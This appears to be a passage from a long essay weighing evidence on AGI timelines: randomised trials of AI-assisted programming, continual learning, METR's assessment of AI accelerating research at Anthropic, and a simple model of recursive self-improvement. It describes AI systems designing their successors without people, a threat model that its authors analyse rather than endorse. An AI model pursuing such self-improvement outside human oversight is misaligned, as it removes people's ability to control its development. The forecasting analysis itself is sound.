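Patel's transcripts are one man's experience. METR has run randomised trials, in which chance decides when people may use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers tossed a simulated coin for each task to decide whether to allow AI. They measured the effect as:

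change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without) − 1

The programmers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that it would save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%.

Patel's argument would explain a slowdown in this setting. The programmers had years of experience with their code, which averaged 1.1 million lines, while the models started each session with no memory of earlier work. But Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, so a lack of lasting memory can't explain the whole slowdown. The models, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are also long out of date. The trial is still useful mainly as a warning that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

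METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

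METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true benefit is probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put people off. Between 30% and 50% of participants admitted holding back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

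Leaving just a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of AI's benefit. For example, a programmer might have ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. If AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, the true saving is 26%. If she keeps those two out of the trial, the researchers will measure 10%.

Faster work on single tasks doesn't guarantee more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They saved 40% more changes with tools that complete lines of code, 140% more once they also had agents to work alongside, and 180% more with agents that work alone, but software releases rose by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, the study found moderately more new apps but no increase in total app use.

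Demirer and colleagues think human work is the bottleneck. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A standard production formula with that elasticity, and equal weights chosen for illustration, shows how strong this effect is:

output = (½ × C^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

C is the amount of coding, and H is the human work that goes with it, such as reviewing changes. Both start at 1. If coding rises by 180% and the human work stays the same, output rises by 24%. With unlimited coding, it would rise by only 26%. On these assumptions, even a perfect coding model would add little until AI could also do the reviewing.

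These results fit Patel's account if reviewers are hard to replace because they know the project and its users. But the results would also look much the same if companies hadn't changed how they approve releases. The lack of extra app use may mean only that people have no more time to spend on their phones. Epoch AI's finding that no model met the standard it expects of its own employees is better evidence of a missing ability, since slow approval can't explain poor work. But it doesn't show whether the models would have done better with six months to learn the job.

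### Attempts to give models a lasting memory

Developers could keep training a model on what it does at work. But Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a neural network stores what it knows across all its weights, so training on new material overwrites the old. Researchers first observed this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in LLMs. The brain divides learning between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly in patterns that overlap very little, and the neocortex, which changes gradually.

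Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that learning on the job was an easier problem than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In late November 2026, Patel was still saying that models lacked basic learning abilities.

Leaving the weights alone and giving the model more room for its input may avoid the problem. If an employee takes six months to become useful, perhaps a model could keep six months of work in its input. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei places this kind of learning somewhere between people's short-term and long-term learning. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that this learning can work over short periods.

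In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel doubts that this approach can work over a whole career. The stored material keeps growing, while people compress what they learn, which helps them apply it elsewhere. What a model learns from one customer also doesn't reach its other copies. A leading company uses between 30% and 50% of its computation to serve users, and Patel complains that the model learns nothing from it.

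Companies hope that reinforcement learning on enough different tasks will make models good at learning anything within a session. Patel thinks slow progress on computer use is a bad sign for this plan. A program can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item, so models should have improved at computer use as fast as they did at coding. But developers can give a thousand agents identical copies of software to practise on, while Amazon would block a thousand agents practising at its checkout. AI may soon be good enough at programming to build realistic copies of such sites. Nobody can build such a copy of an election or a new business, where the result may take years and the model can't go back and try again.

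Mowshowitz also sees a practical obstacle. Companies replace their models every couple of months, so anything a model had learned on the job would have to carry over to its successor.

Developers so far have only partial substitutes for learning on the job. Summaries and long inputs preserve information, and extra training adds a particular skill when someone has prepared the practice material. In 2024, contestants on the first ARC-AGI benchmark adjusted a model's weights for each puzzle before it answered, but learning from a few coloured grids is much simpler than learning from six months of mixed feedback. A model that could learn on the job in general would improve at unfamiliar work from whatever feedback it received, and keep the improvement without losing older skills. An employer could test for this by giving one copy of a model six months in a job, then comparing it with a fresh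 copy that had read all of the first copy's notes. If the experienced copy did no better on new problems, it would have learned little beyond what it had written down.

### The claim that LLMs are the wrong kind of learner

In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one reader suspected that cost and convenience were the only obstacles to continual learning. Another answered that reinforcement learning can't turn a system that learned by imitation into a continual learner, because it has to learn that way from the start. Several prominent researchers hold a version of this stronger view.

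Byrnes's version comes from studying the brain, where he thinks reinforcement learning is much more central than in LLMs. Soon after GPT-4's release, he argued that AI would need reinforcement learning to become dangerously capable, and that the final training of LLMs on human feedback was too minor to count. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a large part of training, with impressive results. Byrnes can take this as support for his emphasis on reinforcement learning, but the change also shows that LLMs can have more of what he thought they lacked.

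In June 2026 he stood by his position but regretted saying that LLMs would "plateau". He now compares them to chess engines such as Stockfish, where each version easily beats the one before but no version will ever take over the world. LLMs could likewise keep improving at many things while remaining bad at others that matter more. This makes his view hard to test, because a high test score counts against it only if the test measures one of those more important abilities. He has also kept some of his reasons private because he fears they could help people build dangerous AI.

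Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks an intelligent system must learn to predict how the world will change, and that text alone is a poor way to learn this. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, wants systems that learn from the consequences of their own actions instead of imitating people. Mowshowitz reports that when Patel raised Sutton's view with Amodei, Amodei called it an interesting puzzle that probably doesn't matter. He pointed out that LLMs begin as blank slates in ways that people don't, so a child's quick learning may be a misleading standard.

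Byrnes is exasperated that people who agree with him about LLMs often conclude that AGI must be far away. If LLMs can't become AGI, he argues, the date depends on when somebody finds the right algorithm, which is hard to predict. The computer scientist Judea Pearl published belief propagation, a way of updating many linked probabilities, in 1982, and Byrnes asks why nobody had done so in 1962. A commenter suggested that people had little use for it before computers, but Byrnes replied that a 1960s mainframe could have run it.

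The example is consistent with both long and short timelines, because an idea can stay undiscovered for 20 years after it becomes usable or turn up next year. Brains prove that an algorithm of the kind Byrnes has in mind exists, and another commenter noted that deep learning, once it took off, improved quickly through many small advances. On this view, LLMs' abilities are weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, apart from the money and research help LLMs provide. A forecaster who accepts this view should spread probability over a wide range of dates, including the next few years.

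### Alexander on new paradigms

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm and tries to estimate how big the change would have to be. LeCun, for example, thinks AGI could come from deep learning but not from LLMs, so on his view it would take an advance about as large as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's LLMs.

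Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, the same rule of thumb that gave an uninformed estimate of a 7% chance of AGI in the five years to 2030. This time he counts from the last advance of the same size. The first two rows below show his figures, and the third applies his method to the oldest advance he dates to a single year.

| An advance as large as | Years since | 25% chance within | Even chance within |
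|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs another advance like deep learning should give it a 25% chance of arriving within about five years. But the same rule implies a far longer wait for someone who thinks the field took a wrong turn much earlier. A person who found all three rows equally plausible would put the chance of the advance within five years at 22%, though AGI could need several such advances.

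Alexander regards these waits as upper limits because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. But Benson-Tilsen's doubts about how many of them do original thinking apply here too.

Second, Alexander argues that new paradigms have usually continued an existing trend. When an old method stopped turning extra computation into better results, a new one took over from about the same point. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the large computers now exist. If LLMs stall, he expects progress to resume after a few months of confusion while companies try proposals they already have. Extrapolating from LLMs could therefore give roughly the right date even if AGI is not an LLM.

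The history of reasoning models supports him. They took over when larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains, and scores kept rising. But this argument works only for abilities that already have a trend. Nobody has a curve showing how well models learn a job over six months, so there is no trend for a new paradigm to continue. In the 1990s, a forecaster could have predicted the strength of future chess programs quite well from past ones, but this would not have helped them predict when computers would hold a conversation.

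Alexander also says that companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving. That could itself delay AGI if LLMs keep getting better at nearly everything except learning on the job, because there may be no stall to make companies change course. But customers would pay a great deal for a model that learned their business, so companies have a reason to look for one before LLMs stop improving.

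### What changed Patel's mind

In early 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Others changed their views too. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that the mood reversed just as he finished explaining why people's timelines were lengthening.

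Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still held that models' weak learning on the job limits their usefulness, and said that GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize problem but couldn't be his video editor. But he had changed his view of whether AI needs the ability to learn on the job to do AI research. In December 2025, he had found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's capacity to learn could discover the algorithm for AGI.

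Results in mathematics and METR's report from inside Anthropic did much to persuade Patel. AI had solved famous problems but had shown no sign that it could ask profound questions or open new fields. He argues that this limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the concepts it introduces, but AI companies just want changes that make their models measurably better, so a machine that tirelessly combines known ideas is worth more to them than to mathematicians.

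Patel also thinks gains on narrow measures carry over to other tasks. The transformer's inventors built it for translation, and developers first refined reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. He suggests measures of general ability that researchers could optimise directly, such as how fast a system masters a new video game, or whether one trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He expects AI researchers to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

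One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work is defining a measure that a model can't cheat and finding data to train on. In reply, Patel cited a study he had paid for that compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data accounted for more of the progress than better designs did. The data had improved mostly through filtering and adding synthetic text, which is ordinary work for AI researchers. That is a fair reason to think AI can automate much of the work behind past gains. But better data hasn't produced a model that learns on the job, so more of the same work may not either.

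Patel's earlier argument about practice also suggests that an automated researcher would struggle to develop a system that learns a job over six months. Each full test would take six months, so the researcher couldn't run thousands in succession. It could use quicker tests, such as new video games, but success on those may not show that a system can learn a job. Astra already learns new games efficiently, and Patel still can't use a model as his editor.

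Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts much of what Patel expects from automation but not the conclusion. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicts that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to train models across many chips. He thinks experiments will become far easier, but that the models won't become "dramatically different in nature" and good ideas will be worth more than good execution. If he is right, automation will bring researchers closer to a system that retains what it learns only to the extent that slow experiments, rather than missing ideas, have kept them from building one.

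## AI speeding up AI research

How much automation can bring AGI forward depends on how much of the remaining work it speeds up. Suppose AGI would take ten years without AI's help, with six spent on programming and experiments and four on waiting for new ideas. If AI makes programming and experiments ten times faster, the total falls to 4.6 years. Even if they took no time, the four years of waiting for ideas would remain.

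Benson-Tilsen doubts that LLMs would more than double the pace of research, which in this example means that they can't help with at least half of the wait. His 2023 median of about 2075 is 49 years away, and even doubling the pace from now on would bring it forward to about 2051. LLMs could therefore shorten the search for the missing ideas without ever supplying them, so measurements of how much AI helps with research may matter more to this dispute than any test score.

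### When the loop sustains itself

Faster research produces better models, which can then speed up research again. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without people. The company said that it hadn't reached that point and that reaching it was "not inevitable".

Whether the loop can keep going without people depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose human researchers find an improvement worth one unit of progress. The better models then help find another *k* units, those lead to *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is less than 1, the total is:

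1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

If *k* is 0.5, the total is two units. The loop doubles what people would have achieved alone, but it fades unless they keep adding improvements. If *k* is exactly 1, each unit leads to another, and progress continues without further human input. If *k* is 1.2, each round is bigger than the last, and the tenth adds about five units.

In practice, *k* rises as models take over more of the work and falls as researchers use up the easy improvements or run short of computing power for experiments.

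A company that has doubled its pace of progress with AI's help may therefore still be far from a self-sustaining loop. If its pace has settled at twice the old one, *k* is only 0.5, and settling at three times the old pace would require a *k* of only 0.67. But a loop with *k* above 1 would pass through the same speeds as it accelerated, so observers can distinguish the two cases only by seeing whether the speed-up keeps growing.

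### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside evidence so far, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff had worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency, figures on staff and computing power, internal surveys, and counts of the code teams had written. They also interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

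METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's team had some disagreements about the evidence.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from a capabilities index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's version, the ECI, assumes that results follow a logistic curve (σ), like the one METR uses for time horizons:

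result = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. Fitting this curve to all the results at once puts every model and benchmark on the same scale. Researchers can then compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model that never took the same tests, as long as results from other models link the two sets of tests.

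Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. Todd couldn't get a clear explanation of how it differs from Epoch AI's. His best guess is that the AECI includes more programming and other tasks for agents, while mathematics has more influence on the top of Epoch AI's scale. He would watch the AECI more closely, because programming by agents matters more for starting the loop.

METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, puts the new trend at about 29 points a year, which implies that the old one was about 15. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other sets of benchmarks and with some models left out, and almost every version gave a similar answer.

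Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, whose training finished between July and October.

METR also looked for anything that might stop this progress within a year, such as a shortage of data, computing power or better algorithms, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck. It had little confidence in this finding because it had changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times as more information arrived. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, which matters because a bottleneck would keep *k* below 1.

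### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but METR doubts that these explain why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The timing gives some support to the idea that AI's help caused the faster trend, which began around October 2025, when Claude was becoming able to program for hours on its own. But it takes time to turn better programming into a better model, so AI's help probably can't explain the start of the trend. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

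In the interviews, one researcher described colleagues finding promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". This is close to Demski's prediction that people would supply the ideas and AI would make them easy to try. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's AI research work from start to finish by August, under human supervision. But CNA reports in *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* that METR found AI couldn't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. METR saw some signs that this would change soon.

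Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had said about six times. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a person's output isn't the same as the company's progress. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and question framing. It also pointed to its own research on how badly people answer such questions. The programmers in its first trial had thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

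Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, but Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculated that if the new code were as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's effective output under each of the standard economic models he tried. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality is a strong one, since code easily gets longer when nobody has to type it. Some of the new code may also be for products rather than research.

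A company's progress should speed up by less than its researchers do. Suppose that half of past progress came from more computing power, which AI doesn't speed up, and half from better algorithms. Algorithms would then have to improve 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. Experiments need chips as well as people, so suppose that algorithmic progress grows only with the square root of research effort. The company would then need almost six times as much research effort. On these invented assumptions, the staff's estimate of 12 would be about twice as high as it should be, but not absurd.

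### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had planned to take extra security and monitoring measures once AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026, the company said in its public risk report that the speed-up was below that level. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from the company's private numbers and said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

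Ajeya Cotra, who developed the biological anchors model, now works at METR. She wasn't speaking as one of the investigators, but after reading their report and Anthropic's policy, she said the company already seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic later said in a filing for its stock market launch that it had crossed the threshold, judging by both the current pace and what it expected from its next models.

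Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted many of METR's conclusions on the day of publication, though he said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full reply. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. He also promised that Anthropic would report its own analysis within weeks.

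Anthropic's agreement adds a little to METR's evidence. Crossing the threshold commits the company to expensive precautions, so it has a reason not to announce this lightly. But a company about to sell shares also benefits from appearing to pull ahead. Anthropic and METR relied on the same internal data, so their assessments aren't independent.

### From AI 2027 to the November update

The AI Futures Project has built its forecasts around this feedback loop from the start. In one ending of *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario, AI research speeds up until AI is superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group's forecast dates had moved later by the end of 2025, when Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. They moved earlier again in 2026, and that August he gave an even chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029.

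Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of the group's forecasters now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027. They give Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which the group equates with AGI, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. As before, these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

They estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, assuming it accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). This puts the real world about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They used several methods to work out what this implies for SAR.

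| Method | What it does | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends AI's recent improvement at judging which research is worth doing | July to September 2027 |
| Staff estimates | Extends employees' reports of how much AI multiplies their work | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extends the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per ECI point | Extends the growing contribution of each further point of capability | July or December 2027 |
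| Davidson's toy model | Assumes a loop that sustains itself through better software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered model | Keeps the runs of the group's earlier model that match a speed-up of 1.7 times | February 2027 |

The first method is the most informative because it assumes little. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives SAR by about the end of 2027, even if AI's help never increases beyond its present level. The method does assume that research taste will keep improving as steadily as test scores have, and that AI can match the best human researchers by improving in the same way. Benson-Tilsen would dispute the second assumption, since the best researchers are good partly because they have new ideas.

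Tom Davidson's toy model assumes that the loop sustains itself, so it can't help settle whether it does. The automation method depends on Anthropic's own description of what Claude does. Todd extrapolated from the same data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year. The methods share so much of their data that their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among six independent forecasts would be.

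To build the filtered model, Lifland and colleagues started with their earlier model, which simulates many possible histories, each with different assumptions about how AI affects research. They kept only the histories in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. In the typical remaining history, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September. When they also required a speed-up of only a factor of 1.2 in May, SAR came later, because the histories that met both conditions had slower growth than the earlier set.

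Hardly any histories passed the first test. The group had published the model's latest forecasts less than three months earlier, and even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues considered changing the model's parameters and structure, but reached no strong conclusion about what had gone wrong. Few other people had expected such a large speed-up either. Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Those forecasts were reasonable for anyone who thought that extra research effort has sharply diminishing returns without extra chips. On the invented assumptions above, a speed-up of 1.3 times takes two and a half times as much effort, while a speed-up of 1.7 times takes almost six times as much.

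A surprise this large could also mean that the measurement is wrong. Suppose someone fully trusted the old model's 4% chance that AI had sped progress up by 1.7 times, and thought METR was four times as likely to report a doubling with that speed-up as without it. After reading METR's report, they should put the chance of such a speed-up at only 14%. The AI Futures Project clearly trusted its model less than that, which is sensible for a new model of something nobody had measured before. But if the model predicted November 2026 poorly, its rarest histories aren't a good basis for predicting February 2027.

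Others shortened their timelines for similar reasons. Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong, and that the report makes him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Patel also shortened his timeline. These are mostly reactions to the same report, so they add little evidence beyond it.

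### A steeper trend or one big jump

Toby Ord offers another interpretation of METR's scores. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such a run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. If he is right, the underlying trend is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In a year when scores rose by 29 points, roughly 21 would come from the trend and eight from the jump.

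The difference matters for forecasts because the company can't repeat the jump every year without greatly increasing its spending. dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and reached an intermediate view. A large jump with Mythos fits the data quite well if the slope also becomes about 1.63 times as steep. As METR had argued, a jump with no change in slope doesn't fit. dprkay also noticed that two of the internal data points share dates with public models, and suspects they are versions of the same pretrained models. If so, the points are less independent than they look on the chart.

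The case for a faster trend is weaker without the unreleased models. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could show a step up at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's conclusion against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

Shlegeris replies to Ord that the scores are only the evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not METR's main reason for believing in the acceleration. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a good reason not to dismiss METR's conclusion just because the published chart has other explanations. METR doesn't accept payment from the companies for its evaluations, and its staff hadn't expected this result. But METR also says that much of the unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations,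 and that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Outsiders can't tell whether Ord's objection also applies to that evidence.

### Whether Anthropic was catching up

Nostalgebraist, who had objected to Cotra's dependence on rough guesses, has a different explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* compares Anthropic's acceleration with one at OpenAI a year earlier. The scores of OpenAI's best models on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when they also began to rise about twice as fast.

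Epoch AI likewise found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it studied, and thinks reasoning models caused it. Nobody attributes OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents doing research, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's acceleration, which came a year later, may have had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning. The leading models aren't improving four times as fast as before 2024, as they should be if help from AI had doubled the pace again after reinforcement learning did.

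This is a serious challenge to METR's guess of 80%. METR thinks a breakthrough in late 2025 couldn't explain why the faster pace has lasted, but OpenAI's faster pace lasted too. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, and that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

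The explanation also has weaknesses. A company that adopts a better training method needs further improvements to keep up the new pace, and AI may have helped find them. Reinforcement learning could also have produced the agents that sped up the research, which would make the two causes hard to separate. The comparison with OpenAI uses public scores, so a recent acceleration there might be visible only in models that OpenAI hasn't released.

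If Anthropic was catching up, its scores should keep rising at roughly the present rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is driving the acceleration and the loop is getting stronger, Anthropic's scores should start rising faster again within a year or so, and so should those of other companies with equally capable models. An index may be a poor way to detect this, because the result depends on which tests it includes. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in late November on how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved, and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss in the scaling laws. It covers only pretraining, but if several companies published it over several years, outsiders could check one part of the claimed acceleration.

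### Fast progress on untidy work

Even if METR is right about the AECI trend, the trend is based on tasks that a program or another model can grade. METR warns that Anthropic's progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

Naam calculated 80% horizons of only minutes from OpenAI's and Google's internal data. He says OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. He thinks benchmarks mislead forecasters because their builders have to choose tasks with a clear right answer.

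His data are weak evidence about whether AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, because they come mostly from OpenAI, since Anthropic hasn't published comparable detail. Even an unreliable assistant can also save researchers a lot of time if they can quickly spot its mistakes, for example when they have Claude test ten ideas and need only one to work.

The data are stronger evidence against SAR in 2027. A company could rely on AI researchers alone only if nobody had to catch their mistakes. Suppose a research project has 20 steps and the AI gets each one right 80% of the time. Working alone, it would finish without an error only about 1% of the time, but if a person checked every step, most projects could succeed. To finish half of its projects without that person, the AI would have to get each step right almost 97% of the time. The speed-up METR measured could therefore continue for some time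 before AI could replace people, and until then people would limit how fast the loop could run.

The index can also understate progress. METR points out that scores on mathematics tests haven't accelerated much, even though AI has started to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. If AI research resembles mathematics in this respect, Anthropic's models may have become more useful to its researchers than the AECI indicates.

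Neither the index nor the staff's experience shows how much AI helps with finding new ideas about intelligence. If AI speeds up only the six years of programming and experiments in the opening example, and by 1.7 times, the ten-year wait falls to about seven and a half. If the feedback loop makes that work far faster, the wait approaches four years but can't fall below that unless AI also helps find the ideas. Trying ten suggestions in an afternoon might help find them, if good ideas come from seeing many experiments fail. Benson-Tilsen thinks they mostly come from long thought by a few unusual people, and nothing METR was able to publish measures whether AI has sped that up.

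## How to weigh the evidence

Benson-Tilsen and Demski can draw different conclusions from the same new result without either making a mistake. The result may be evidence about difficulty (how many ideas AGI still needs) or about speed (how fast people will get through the remaining work). If both expected the result, it shouldn't change either's estimate of the difficulty much, however impressive it is.

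### Which results divide the two views

| Result | Benson-Tilsen's view | Demski's view | Mainly evidence about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent conversation | Surprising | Surprising | Difficulty |
| GPT-2's command of language from about as much text as a person gets | Beside the point | Surprising | Difficulty |
| Software tasks that take people a week | Expected | Expected | Speed |
| Efficient play in unfamiliar games | Fits less well | Fits well | Difficulty |
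| Hundreds of claimed results on open mathematical problems | Fits if models recombined known ideas | Fits well | Difficulty |
| No useful tests of AI designed by models | Fits well | Fits if the weakness is temporary | Difficulty |
| Anthropic's models improving twice as fast | Fits | Fits well | Speed |

The results in mathematics and at Anthropic surprised forecasters most, but neither is strong evidence for one view over the other. Forecasters were surprised by how soon models solved hard problems, while Benson-Tilsen's claim is about what kind of thinking the solutions required. The games and the badly designed tests are more useful for comparing the two views, but they support opposite sides.

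LLMs' fluent conversation surprised both men, and Demski has described misjudging his own expectations. In 2016, he privately gave a 50% chance that deep learning was the right approach to AGI. If it was, he expected AGI based on language to come first, with far more stored knowledge than ability to handle new problems. That describes LLMs fairly well, yet he was surprised and confused when they appeared, and he concluded that his real probability had been well below 50%. People who never wrote down a forecast have even less evidence of how likely a result once seemed to them.

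Benson-Tilsen argues that the evidence for general intelligence doesn't keep growing as LLMs learn to do more tasks. The early models had already ruled out some explanations of what LLMs are, and he thinks further successes of the same kind fit all the explanations that remain. He added that this reasoning was unclear to him and probably flawed. It holds for successes that every remaining explanation predicts equally well, such as slightly longer programming tasks, but not for a success that one of them makes unlikely. He has named some of those himself, such as new concepts that mathematicians want to use.

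### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AGI needs no new idea, 30% that it needs one and 60% that it needs five. New ideas arrive at random, one every eight years on average. If no idea is missing, she gives developers a 90% chance of building AGI within ten years, since they could still run out of money or fail at the engineering.

At that rate, the average number of ideas in ten years is *m* = 10/8 = 1.25. The chance of getting exactly *n* of them is:

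P(n) = e^(−m) × m^n / n!

This gives a 29% chance of no ideas in ten years, 36% of one, 22% of two, 9% of three, 3% of four and about 1% of five or more. The chance of having enough ideas in time is therefore 71% if AGI needs one and about 1% if it needs five.

The Erlang distribution extends this calculation to any date. The *k*th idea has arrived by a given date unless fewer than *k* have, so:

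P(kth idea has arrived) = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

Here *m* is the number of years divided by eight. If one idea is missing, the chance that it arrives in any given year is about 12%, however long people have already waited. If five are missing, the yearly chance of getting the last one starts near zero and rises as the earlier ones arrive. Benson-Tilsen's 2023 forecast has roughly this shape, with less probability per year in the first 10 to 15 years than in the following decades. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he also suggested stretching the distribution to reflect how many people will be doing original research. If that number doubled, and that made ideas come twice as fast, each calendar year would count as two.

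Weighting the three cases by their probabilities gives the forecaster's overall chance of AGI within ten years:

0.1 × 90% + 0.3 × 71% + 0.6 × 1% = 31%

More than two-thirds of this comes from the case where one idea is missing.

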